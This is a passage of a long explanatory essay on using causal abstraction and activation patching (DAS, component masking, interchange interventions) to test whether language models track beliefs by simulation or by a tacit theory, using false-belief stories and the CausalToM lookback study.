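Anna's registration and the place where she last saw the marble have the same value under every intervention in the table. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at what else the variable does, for instance whether it affects several predictions about Anna or just one. The table also doesn't separate theory-theory from a behaviour rule with a clause for phone calls, so that pair would need the same check.

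Theory-theory and the selection model disagree about the effect of changing R only because of how we wrote F_B. A theory-theorist might reason that Anna saw what happened, so she believes whatever is true, and write B = R if P = 1. This model would then predict "shelf" when R is set to the shelf, as the selection model does. The two would still differ on inhibition, because only the selection model has a component that suppresses the true candidate. If a researcher finds such a component and weakens it, the selection model predicts "box" for the story in which Anna was away.

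In one case, no experiment can decide between simulation and theory-theory. Suppose a network has Heal's two systems, in the form of two identical copies of f. Heal would call this simulation. Stich and Nichols would call it theory-theory, because for them the dispute is about whether the predictor uses a tacit theory stored outside the predictor's own practical reasoning system. Both descriptions are of the same causal model, so they predict the same result for every intervention.

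### The argument that simulation is a tacit theory

Some philosophers think this problem is much wider, and that simulation always uses a theory. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that people need knowledge of minds to imagine having another person's beliefs, just as they need knowledge of physics to imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind. Goldman replied that people need a theory to simulate a bridge because they are not bridges, but they already have a decision-making process like other people's and can run it without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected that they must at least assume that others resemble them, which is already a claim about psychology. One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that simulation works because people are in fact alike, and the simulator doesn't need to know that they are.

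A more exact version of the argument depends on what it takes to know a theory tacitly. Gareth Evans proposed a criterion for this, which Martin Davies developed. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned a hundred facts, one for each sentence, while another learned twenty, one for each word. Both understand the same sentences. But if the speaker who learned word by word forgets one name, they stop understanding ten sentences at once, and if they come to think the name refers to someone else, they reinterpret all ten.

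Under what Robins calls the mirroring constraint in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles corresponds to a separate state inside that person, and that state causally connects inputs to conclusions in the way the principle connects them logically. The constraint is meant to distinguish someone who has the theory from someone who only behaves as if they did, and from someone who has a different theory with the same consequences.

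Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, applied the criterion to an imaginary case. Suppose people could unhook their own heart, feed it pretend inputs and watch what it did. If asked what happens to someone who climbs three flights of stairs, they would run the test and answer that the heart rate rises to 120. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole class of answers. If illness changed one of these features, those answers would change together, as they would if someone altered an axiom in a theory of hearts. The criterion therefore implies that the heart's owner tacitly knows such a theory. It also implies that anyone who predicts other people by running their own mind on pretend inputs tacitly knows a theory of minds.

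Heal admits that this would be an odd kind of knowledge. It seems guaranteed to be true, at least if other people's hearts are similar, and nobody could forget part of it.

Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, had suggested a way to avoid this problem. A predictor might imagine "I believe that the marble is in the basket", or simply imagine that the marble is in the basket. Only the first is about a belief. A process that leads from one thought about the marble to another does not embody a theory of psychology, even if it embodies a theory of something else. Heal objected that the predictor still starts from a thought about Anna and ends with one, so whatever happens in between helps to produce conclusions about Anna and falls under the criterion.

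In *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, Davies and Stone broke the process into stages to answer this. In their example, which Robins discusses, Vincent wants to know what Yvonne will conclude.

1. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and believes "not B".
2. He takes on these thoughts himself: A or B, and not B.
3. He concludes: A.
4. He predicts that Yvonne believes A.

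Going from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 requires a psychological assumption, roughly that her mind works like his. But the simulation is the step from 2 to 3, which uses a rule of logic and no claim about how people think.

Robins replies that this fails for more typical predictions. Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, believes she will go if it is sunny, and believes it is sunny. If Vincent loses track of whether "it is sunny" is something she believes or something she wants, he will predict the wrong thing. Robins concludes that the inputs have to include information about mental states, so the middle step is psychological after all. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) divides the cases in a similar way. It finds little risk of collapse for reasoning about what is true, but a very great risk for decisions if they are "Humean", meaning roughly that they always require a desire as well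 as a belief.

In the marble models, the objection therefore applies more to d, which predicts where Anna will go, than to f, which predicts what she thinks. Even for d, the objection seems hasty. d takes the place and the desire as separate inputs, so it distinguishes them without any thought such as "Anna desires this". People's own decisions also require beliefs and desires to play different roles, but this does not imply that people decide by applying a theory about themselves.

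Other simulation theorists reject the criterion. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft say that if it turns simulation into theory, the criterion is at fault, and Goldman insists on a "tolerably clear contrast" between the two. Robins answers that they offer no replacement, and that without one researchers lose their means of finding out which tacit theory someone uses. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) also defends the criterion against the philosopher Crispin Wright, arguing that his alternative presupposes it. Bill Wringe accepts that simulation collapses into theory but still thinks simulation would be the deeper explanation, because its truth would make theory-theory true and not the other way round. Robins responds that any specific version of theory-theory would be deeper than the general view in the same sense.

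Heal's own solution is to stop treating the dispute as one about inner mechanisms. On this view, the ability to think about someone's thoughts extends the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, whereas a theory-theorist holds that the two abilities are separable. Heal compares this to the way the ability to consider what might be the case extends the ability to judge what is. Heal thinks that even if different brain areas were active when people reason about what is and what might be, this would not show that they had two theories. A simulation theory of this kind makes no definite prediction about patching, so no result in the table would count strongly against it.

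### Tacit knowledge and causal abstraction

The Evans–Davies criterion anticipates much of causal abstraction. Both require the parts of a theory to match the parts of the system, in addition to the answers matching. Both also depend on what would happen if one part changed. Evans's forgetful speaker corresponds to a network from which a researcher has removed a component, and a speaker who revises the meaning of a name corresponds to a network in which the researcher has replaced a component.

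But an interchange intervention swaps values, and the principles of a theory are rules, so the closest counterpart of changing a principle is altering f. The criterion also has no equivalent of the alignment map or IIA. Evans and Davies had to wait for people to learn, forget or change their minds, so they had less need for such details.

The collapse argument holds when the causal model leaves out the predictor's own reasoning. If the high-level model covers only Anna, with the variables O_Anna, M and B, it can be matched both by a network that reuses its own reasoning and by one that applies a separate rule about Anna. If matching the model counts as having a tacit theory, both networks have one, and Heal is right that the dispute disappears. But if the model also includes the network's own judgement, R, altering f distinguishes the two networks, because the first uses a single mechanism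 to produce R and B and the second uses two.

Philosophers can still disagree about whether to call a shared mechanism a theory. Davies notes that Stich and Nichols are willing to count it as a win for simulation theory if people use the same stored theory to make their own decisions and to predict other people.

### Predicting choices that surprise people

Long before anyone could alter a mechanism, Stich and Nichols looked for a test that used people's mistakes. If people predict others' behavior with a theory of psychology, they should go wrong wherever the theory is wrong or incomplete. If they simulate others with their own decision-making, gaps in their knowledge of psychology should not matter. Stich and Nichols called theory-based predictions "cognitively penetrable" because they are affected by what the predictor believes or doesn't know about psychology, and held that simulated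 predictions are not.

Stich and Nichols then looked for choices that surprise people. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for a significantly higher price to sell it than people who had simply received one. Another group watched one of two videotapes of this situation, which differed only in whether the person chose the ticket. Those who saw the person choose did not predict a higher price. In a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, people examined a mug, imagined that it was theirs and said what they would sell it for. When they then received such a mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. Stich and Nichols argued that if people had made these predictions by running their own decision-making on the right pretend inputs, the predictions should have been correct.

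Heal accepted that ignorance should not spoil a well-prepared simulation, but denied that false beliefs cannot affect one. They could do so at three points:

- before the simulation, by supplying the wrong pretend beliefs
- during it, for example by making the predictor angry or cutting short a search of memory
- after it, by leading the predictor to override the result

Stich and Nichols conceded this and withdrew the claim that simulation is impenetrable. But neither side thought false beliefs explained the lottery and mug results.

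Heal's explanation was that simulation covers only rational connections between thoughts, and owning a mug does not make it better. Stich and Nichols replied that this notion of rationality is loose enough to fit the results. A study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. One traveller's flight left on time, and the other's left five minutes ago. In the study, 96% of people said the one who had just missed the flight would be more upset, and they are probably right. Yet it is hard to see why being more upset by a near miss is more rational than asking a high price for one's own mug.

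Stich and Nichols suggested dropping rationality and saying only that some mental mechanisms accept pretend inputs while others do not. As they recognised, a simulation theorist can then explain any error after the fact by saying that the mechanism behind the choice doesn't run on pretend inputs. A theory-theorist can do the same by saying the theory people use is incomplete. The experiments therefore count against the claim that people simulate every kind of decision, but not against more limited versions of simulation theory.

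Correct predictions from a language model are not much help either, because its training data may have included the mug experiments, and it may predict the higher price from stored information about people. One can instead look for the component that raises the model's own selling price and remove it. The model's own price should then fall, and its predictions of other people's prices should fall too if they depend on the same mechanism, but not if they come from a separate theory.

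Patching could also locate the contamination that Heal described, in which a false belief about psychology spoils a prediction. The researcher runs the model without that belief and copies the output of its decision step, d, into the spoiled run. If the prediction is still wrong, the false belief must have acted after d. If the prediction is now correct, the researcher repeats the test but copies only the inputs to d. If that also corrects the prediction, the inputs were wrong; otherwise, the error arose inside d.

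### Choosing the next intervention

With many candidate models, researchers need a method for deciding what to test next and when to stop. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose one called Interventional Separation Selection, or ISS. It starts from a set of causal models that all fit the ordinary observations, a family of admissible interventions, and a cost for each intervention, which depends on how many variables it moves away from their observed values. It then repeats three steps:

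1. Find an admissible intervention, within a chosen cost limit, on which at least two surviving models disagree.
2. Run it on the real system.
3. Discard every model that predicted a different outcome.

ISS stops when no intervention within the limit distinguishes any two remaining models. If the true model was in the starting set, it is never discarded, so every remaining model agrees with the real system on every admissible intervention within the limit, including those not tested. No amount of ordinary observation can guarantee this, because the candidates all predict the same observations. Each test removes at least one model, so n candidates need at most n − 1 tests.

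For example, we could apply this to five models of Anna's story: the four in the table and the version with two identical copies of f. Suppose only swaps of values are admissible and the network answers as follows.

| Intervention | Network's answer | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a belief that Anna got by being told | shelf | behaviour rule |
| Swap the actual location when Anna saw the move | box | selection |
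| Swap M from a reality question into a belief question | basket | theory-theory with different steps |

The two remaining models are simulation with one shared f and simulation with two copies of f. No swap of values separates them, so ISS stops with both still in place. If the researcher also allows alterations of f, one more test will separate them. ISS never runs the swap of a belief that Anna got by seeing, because all five models predict "shelf" for it.

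Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using pictures of three handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They coloured each digit so that its ink always matched its size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new pictures of this kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network was responding to. The researchers checked the certificates against every admissible intervention, and all held when the true model was among the candidates.

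ISS would be harder to use on a language model, because the basic version discards a candidate after one wrong prediction. If the network followed one of the theories 90% of the time, ISS would soon discard them all. Researchers would have to compare the candidates' success rates over many stories instead, and the guarantee would no longer be exact.

The larger difficulty is that the true model may not be among the candidates. If ISS discards every candidate, the true model was not among them, but a wrong candidate can also survive. Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. ISS still issued certificates, and some of them were false for interventions on that unit, with no sign of the problem. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates.

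The five models of Anna's story all assume that the answer passes through a single value for where the marble is from her point of view. A network might have a second route from the story to the answer. The swap that ISS skipped is a good check for this, because all five models are wrong if the network does not answer "shelf".

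## How to write the test stories and locate each variable in the network

A researcher running a separating intervention needs pairs of stories that differ in the right way and a place in the network to swap activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual steps for explaining a network's behaviour by hand. Researchers pick a behaviour the network performs well, decide what to treat as the network's parts, intervene to find the parts that matter, work out what each one does, and evaluate the result. To test mindreading, they also have to write the stories with the planned swaps in mind.

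### Choosing a network and the stories to keep

The network needs downloadable weights, since nobody can patch a model they can only reach through a company's servers. It also has to solve the task. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) tested 15 models on CausalToM, their own set of simple stories, and kept the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 87% without those sentences but 43% with them.

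Researchers then usually discard pairs in which the network gets a story wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that a failed swap should count against the hypothesis, not against the network's ability to do the task.

But discarding the stories that the network gets wrong can hide a shortcut. Suppose a network names the empty container whenever the question contains "thinks", and otherwise names the container with the marble. It answers every false-belief question and every reality question correctly, and fails only on belief questions where Anna watched the move. Once the researcher discards those failures, only stories on which the shortcut works remain. It is safer to check the accuracy on each kind of story first, and to reject the network if its accuracy on any kind is below a set level.

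### Changing one thing at a time

Existing stories are often hard to vary. Prakash and colleagues give an example from the BigToM dataset in which someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the counterfactual story keeps the gate closed, the rest of the text still describes a flood, so the story no longer makes sense.

A template avoids this. The one for the marble story could be "The room has a basket and a box. Anna puts the marble in the basket. Anna leaves. Ben moves the marble to the box." The researcher can change either place, the order in the first sentence, "leaves" to "stays", or the question, and the story still makes sense. "Leaves" and "stays" are both single words, so the two stories usually have the same number of tokens and the later words line up. The researcher can swap activations at a word that is the same in both stories, such as "Ben". Any difference between the two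 activations must come from the earlier text.

If two variables change together in every pair of stories, no swap can separate them. Suppose the first sentence always names the basket first and Anna always puts the marble in the basket. Swapping a direction that carries "the container mentioned first" then gives the same result as swapping one that carries "the place where Anna put the marble". To separate the two, the researcher has to add stories that begin "The room has a box and a basket" but are otherwise the same. Seeing and believing also change together unless some stories include something like the earlier phone call.

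The most informative swaps are those whose predicted answer is wrong for both stories. If the answer matches the original story, the patch may simply have done nothing, and if it matches the counterfactual story, the patch may have carried over the finished answer. In the earlier example, where we swapped in only the fact that Anna was watching, the predicted answer was "box", while the answers to the two stories were "basket" and "shelf". A network is very unlikely to produce "box" without combining the new fact with the original story's locations.

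*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) uses this idea to tell two kinds of information apart. The network is given a text describing which object is in which box and has to output the contents of one box. In the counterfactual text, the objects are different and the question is about another box. If a patch carries the object, the network outputs an object that is not in the original text. If the patch carries only the label of the box in the counterfactual question, the network outputs the object in that box in the original text.

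### Blocking shortcuts

Each story should contain at least two places that could be the answer, and the researcher should vary everything that might give the answer away. In the usual false-belief story, Anna leaves, the first container mentioned is the one she used, and the question is about her belief. Varying these three features gives eight kinds of story. To show how much this helps, the table lists how often some simple rules give the right answer.

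| Rule | Usual story | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Name the container mentioned first | 100% | 50% |
| Name the empty container | 100% | 25% |
| Name the container with the marble | 0% | 75% |
| After "thinks", name the empty container; otherwise, the one with the marble | 100% | 75% |
| After "thinks", name the place where Anna last saw the marble; otherwise, where it is | 100% | 100% |

Two of the shortcuts reach 75% accuracy even on the full set, so a model with that score may just be using one of them. The last rule gives the right answer for every story in the set, and only stories like the one with the phone call can show whether a model is using it.

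Trott and colleagues tested 41 models on stories that balanced the order of mention, and they asked no reality questions, so any rule based only on wording or order would score 50%. The models averaged 56.4%. Larger models had a stronger bias towards the false-belief answer after "thinks", so a researcher can't avoid it by choosing a bigger network. Two remedies are to mix questions about what Anna thinks with questions about where she will look, and to use the same verb in both stories of a pair so that the patch can't transfer a difference in wording.

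### Finding the layer and the word

Researchers start by swapping whole residual vectors, one layer and one token at a time. A network with 80 layers reading a story of 60 tokens has 4,800 such vectors. Researchers can reduce this to 480 by trying only six tokens, for example the verb "leaves", the two containers, the name in the question, and the last two tokens before the answer.

Researchers can patch activations in either direction between two versions of a story. Suppose the first version is about Anna and the second is about Clara, so only the first gives a basis for answering a question about Anna. If patching an activation from Clara's story into Anna's makes the network lose the right answer, the network needed the information at that location. If patching an activation from Anna's story into Clara's restores the right answer, that location supplies enough of the missing information.

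A whole vector carries everything the network has stored at that point, so this step gives only a location. To learn what the network has stored there, researchers have to swap part of the vector.

### One swap by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network small enough to check with a calculator. It has two inputs and answers "yes" only if both are 1. We can let x₁ be 1 if Anna is watching and x₂ be 1 if the marble moves, so that the network answers whether Anna sees it move. Its two neurons are

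h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

In the original story, the marble moves while Anna is away, so the neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is "no". In the counterfactual story, she watches it move, so the values are (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is "yes". If we swap in only the fact that she is watching, the answer should become "yes".

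Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for watching and swap that neuron alone. The neurons become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, and the answer is still "no". Each neuron mixes the two facts, like the tilted axes described earlier, so we first rotate by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

The original story now has the values (0, 1) and the counterfactual story has (1, 1), so y₁ represents watching and y₂ represents moving. We replace the original story's y₁ with the counterfactual's, get (1, 1), and rotate back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, and the answer is "yes".

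Swapping h₁ alone gives the wrong answer on only one of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, the pair we just used, so a small sample could easily miss it.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the angle, and a residual vector has thousands of dimensions. Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, finds the rotation by trial and correction. The researcher picks a layer, a token and a number of dimensions, k. A computer then adjusts a rotation R to minimise

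Σ Loss(network's output on o after swapping the first k coordinates of Rh, output of H on o after X ← X(c))

Here h is the activation vector, H is the high-level model, X is the variable we are looking for, and the sum runs over pairs of an original story o and a counterfactual story c. The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the answer H predicts. The network's weights do not change.

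Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained on the task described earlier, comparing two pairs of objects. When the network had 16 neurons in each layer, DAS found subspaces in the first layer that represented whether each pair matched, with an IIA of 1.00. A search through groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

They then looked inside the subspaces they had found. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Its IIA was also 1.00. But a second rotation within that subspace could isolate the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98, so the network had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

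A subspace for Anna's belief needs the same check, because it might hold the marble's two locations and whether she saw the move, which later layers then combine. If so, part of the subspace should carry only whether she saw the move, and swapping that part should change the answer from "basket" to "box".

The subspace misses part of the variable if k is too small and includes other information if k is too large. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tries several values of k and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation.

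### Learning a mask

Desiderata-based Component Masking, or DCM, starts from a list of parts and learns which ones to swap. The desiderata are requirements that the right parts must meet, each given as story pairs with the answer expected after the swap. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) applied DCM to 1,640 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in LLaMA-13B to find the parts that fetch the value of x in a sum such as x + y. Swapping in these parts from a counterfactual input with a different x should change the answer, but swapping them in from one that only changes plus to minus should not, because the value of x is the same.

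| Requirements used in training | Correct when x changes | Correct when only the operation changes |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | 93% | 11% |
| Both | 84% | 82% |

With only the first requirement, the method picked parts in late layers, which probably write the finished answer. The test set therefore also needs pairs in which nothing should change. For Anna's belief, these would include questions about reality, whose answers should stay the same when her belief changes.

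Prakash and colleagues use a version that selects directions within a residual vector. They record the vectors from 500 stories at one layer and token and compute their singular vectors, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the recorded activity each accounts for. Each direction gets a number m between 0 and 1, and training minimises

−(score the network gives to the predicted answer) + λ × (sum of all m)

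The second term penalises using many directions, and a larger λ gives a smaller subspace. After training, they round each m to 0 or 1. If V is the matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the swap is

W = VVᵀ

h_new = Wh_c + (I − W)h_o

where h_o and h_c are the vectors from the original and counterfactual runs and I is the identity matrix. The first part of the sum takes the chosen directions from the counterfactual run, and the second keeps everything else from the original. In the two-neuron network, V is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). Then Wh_c = (0.94, 0.34) and (I − W)h_o = (−0.34, 0.94), which again add up to (0.60, 1.28).

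DAS can choose any directions. To find ten directions in a vector of 8,000 numbers, it must learn 80,000 numbers, whereas this version of DCM makes at most 500 yes-or-no choices. DCM is therefore less likely to overfit the training stories, but it can miss a variable that doesn't line up with a few singular vectors.

### Controls

The first control is to swap random subspaces with the same number of dimensions at the same place. If they score as well as the learned subspace, the result is no evidence that the learned subspace encodes the variable. This control is easy to pass, because ten random directions in an 8,000-dimensional space contain on average about 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so swapping them usually changes nothing. Random directions drawn from the leading singular vectors, where the network's activity is concentrated, are harder to beat.

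A stricter control repeats the whole search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues did this and found that DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks. When the hidden layer was far larger than the input, DAS could raise it, because the search had many accidental patterns to choose from.

The final score has to come from stories that were not used in the search. Many of the results in Geiger and colleagues' paper, including those above, were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses three separate sets: one to find candidate places, one to choose among them and set the strength of the swap, and one for the final test. For false-belief stories, the last set should also have new names, containers and wording.

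Researchers should fix the passing score before they see any results. Suppose 480 places are all useless, and each has an even chance of giving the predicted answer on any pair. With 80 pairs, the best of them would score about 0.67 by luck.

When a score falls between failure and success, it helps to check which swaps succeed. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to work out whether "(a and b) or c" is true, and found a place that seemed to hold the answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked in both directions. In the larger group, "a and b" was nearly always false, so the answer was nearly always the value of c. The place tracked c, not the full answer. They recovered the whole rule by applying the method again to each new variable. In the marble story, a direction that carries only the marble's final location would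 match Anna's belief whenever she watches the move, so it could be mistaken for her belief. Grouping the stories would reveal this, because the successful swaps would mostly be between stories in which she watches.

### When the network has made copies

A swap at the right place can also fail to change the answer because the network has copied the information. Suppose a network gives Anna a tag meaning "first character" and copies it to two places, one next to the container she used and one at the question. To answer, it picks the container whose tag matches the question's. If we change the original tag before the network copies it, both copies change and still match, so the answer stays the same and we might wrongly conclude that the tag doesn't matter.

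To fix this, we freeze one copy. We change the tag at Anna's name but hold the activations at the container to their values from the unaltered run. The two copies then differ, so the network should pick the other container. Prakash and colleagues saw the predicted change when they froze the second site this way, but not when they left it free. If we instead patch after the network has made its copies, changing only one breaks the match, and we may have to change both.

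### Practising on networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check the whole procedure on networks built to follow a particular theory. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to build them, called interchange intervention training. The researcher decides where in the network the variable should be, and the computer adjusts the network's weights until swaps at that place have the effects that the high-level model predicts. If the loss reaches zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The objective is much like that of DAS, except that DAS keeps the network fixed and searches for the variable.

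In the simplest example, a network computes "a and b" from two neurons and answers all four inputs correctly. But six of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each neuron, give the wrong result, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. In one of these six, the two neurons add up to exactly 1.0, but the network answers "true" only when the sum exceeds 1.0. A single training step on one swap raised the IIA to 100% without changing any answer the network gives when nothing is swapped.

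A researcher could train a set of networks for each theory of mindreading, all giving the same answers to unaltered stories. A colleague who doesn't know which theory each network was trained on would then locate the variables, run the interventions that separate the theories and name the theory behind each network. The colleague must also not know where the variables are, or the exercise would test only the interventions and not the search. If the colleague recognises 19 of 20 selection networks but mistakes half the behaviour-rule networks for theory-theory ones, the stories don't yet separate those two kinds well enough.

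Training on swaps of values can't ensure that a network meant to simulate uses one shared f and not two identical copies. The researcher has to build the sharing in, for example by making the network run the same block of weights once on its own evidence and once on Anna's. Even if the method works on small networks like these, it may not work on a large language model, where the same information may sit among thousands of other features.

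Practicing on a network whose connections are known can expose a bad method. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to use a known set of connections to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing should give 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection separately, the most direct method, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of their random control. They suggest they may have used too few examples because this method is slow, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss effects that several have together.

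### How well the locating methods work

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a set of tasks and models for comparing such methods. One part tests how well the methods find a given variable. In multiple-choice science questions, for example, one variable is the position of the right answer and another is its letter. The counterfactual question changes both, so if a swap transfers only the position from it, the network should output the letter at that position in the original question. The table shows the IIA for Gemma-2 2B, in per cent, averaged over layers and for the best layer.

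| Method | Position: average | Position: best layer | Letter: average | Letter: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 88 | 88 | 94 |
| Mask over single neurons | 63 | 80 | 82 | 99 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 74 | 63 | 100 |

DAS had the best averages on most tasks, but for the letter, using the whole vector at its best layer worked better. This makes sense if the network no longer uses the position at that layer, only the letter. DAS is more useful in layers where the network uses both. A mask over features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts, did no better than a mask over ordinary neurons.

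Later work has mostly made the search faster. Chang and colleagues record how the answers across many pairs change when they swap each high-level variable, and when they swap the activations at each place in the network. They then match variables to places with similar patterns of change. For example, if swapping whether Anna saw the move should change the answer only in pairs 1, 4 and 7, a place where a swap changes only those answers, and in the same way, is a good candidate. They start with whole tokens and layers, then search within the best matches. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, running DAS only at the selected places was nearly as accurate as running it everywhere and took about a twentieth of the time.

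MIB includes some variables that none of its methods could locate. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. The results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance, and those for Llama-3.1 8B were only slightly encouraging. These models may add in some other way, or they may store the carried one in a form that no set of linear directions can capture. A failed search for Anna's belief would have the same two possible explanations.

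## Worked case of testing a pointer-based model of belief tracking

Prakash and colleagues followed most of the steps described above to find out how a network answers questions about a character's beliefs. They wrote stories that allow clean swaps, stated a high-level model and tested its variables one at a time. They took much of their model from earlier work on how networks track which object is in which box, and they did not set out to compare theories of mindreading. But theirs is the fullest test so far of a causal model of belief tracking, so we can ask which of the theories it supports.

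### Stories about who filled what

In a typical CausalToM story, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question is what one character believes is in one of the containers. The researchers can change each name, object and state (here, the drink) independently, choosing from 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states. Some versions add two sentences about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." In versions without these sentences, neither character is aware of the other's actions.

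The table shows how often the three networks that qualified for the study answered correctly.

| Network | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |

Most of the experiments are on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and use only stories that it answers correctly.

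Nobody refills a container in the CausalToM stories, so no character has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't, and the correct answer is either the actual drink or "unknown". CausalToM therefore tests whether a network can track ignorance, which is an easier task than tracking false beliefs.

The prompt also starts with instructions that characters form a belief only by performing an action or by being able to observe it, and that the network should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The instructions therefore state explicitly the link between seeing and believing, which theory-theorists think people know tacitly.

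### Ordering labels

Suppose a network is given a text saying that Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map, and then has to complete "Box Z contains the". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of Llama2-7B that encodes whether a box comes first, second or third in the text. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along this direction, the output changed to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". They also added filler text so that boxes at different places in the order were the same distance from the start of the text, to check that the direction encodes order rather than distance.

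Prakash and colleagues think Llama-3-70B-Instruct attaches such ordering labels to the characters, objects and states in a story. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get label 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get label 2. The labels depend on order rather than on the words themselves, so Carla would get label 1 if she came first.

### Looking back from the question

The question comes after the story, so the network has to process "beer" and "coffee" before there is any sign of which one matters. Prakash and colleagues call the network's solution a lookback. The network copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word alongside the payload, which is the information the network may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later word. When an attention head finds an address that matches the pointer, it copies the payload to that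 later word.

Attention heads can do this because of how they choose where to read. A head turns the vector at the later word into a query q and the vector at each earlier word into a key k, and gives each earlier word a weight proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of these vectors. If the pointer and the address are copies of the same thing, q · k can be large. Suppose q · k / √d is 5 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer". "Coffee" then gets about 148 times as much weight, so nearly everything the head brings forward comes from there.

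The high-level model uses two lookbacks. The binding lookback finds the label of the right state, and the answer lookback then uses that label to fetch the word.

pointer = (label of the character in the question, label of the object in the question)

L = the state label stored at the address that equals the pointer

A = the word whose state label is L

In the story of Bob and Carla, the address at "beer" is (1, 1) and its state label is 1. The address at "coffee" is (2, 2) and its state label is 2.

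| Question | Pointer | L | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | (1, 1) | 1 | beer |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | (2, 2) | 2 | coffee |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | (1, 2) | no match | unknown |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | (2, 1) | no match | unknown |

Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for this model has no rule for the last two rows. If no address matches, L has no value. The model explains how the network finds a drink, but not how it answers "unknown".

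### An answer that matches neither story

In the original story, the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual story, Carla and her cup are mentioned first, the drinks are new, and she fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues swapped the residual vector at the last token before the answer, one layer at a time, and the result depends on what information that vector carries.

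| What the vector carries | Value in the counterfactual story | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The names in the question | Carla, cup | coffee |
| The state label | 1 | beer |
| The finished answer | tea | tea |

When the swap was at layers 34 to 52, the network output "beer" in almost all of the 80 pairs, but it output "tea" when the swap was after layer 56. So the network seems to fetch the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

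"Tea" is not surprising, because the last vector in any network must eventually determine the next word. "Beer" is much stronger evidence, because it is the wrong answer to both stories. A patch that simply damaged the lookup might occasionally produce "beer" too, but it is unlikely to do so in nearly every pair.

Both pieces of information also occupy few dimensions. Using Desiderata-based Component Masking, Prakash and colleagues found that they could get the same effects by swapping 20 of the 8,192 dimensions in the case of the state label and 33 in the case of the answer.

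### Labels at the drinks

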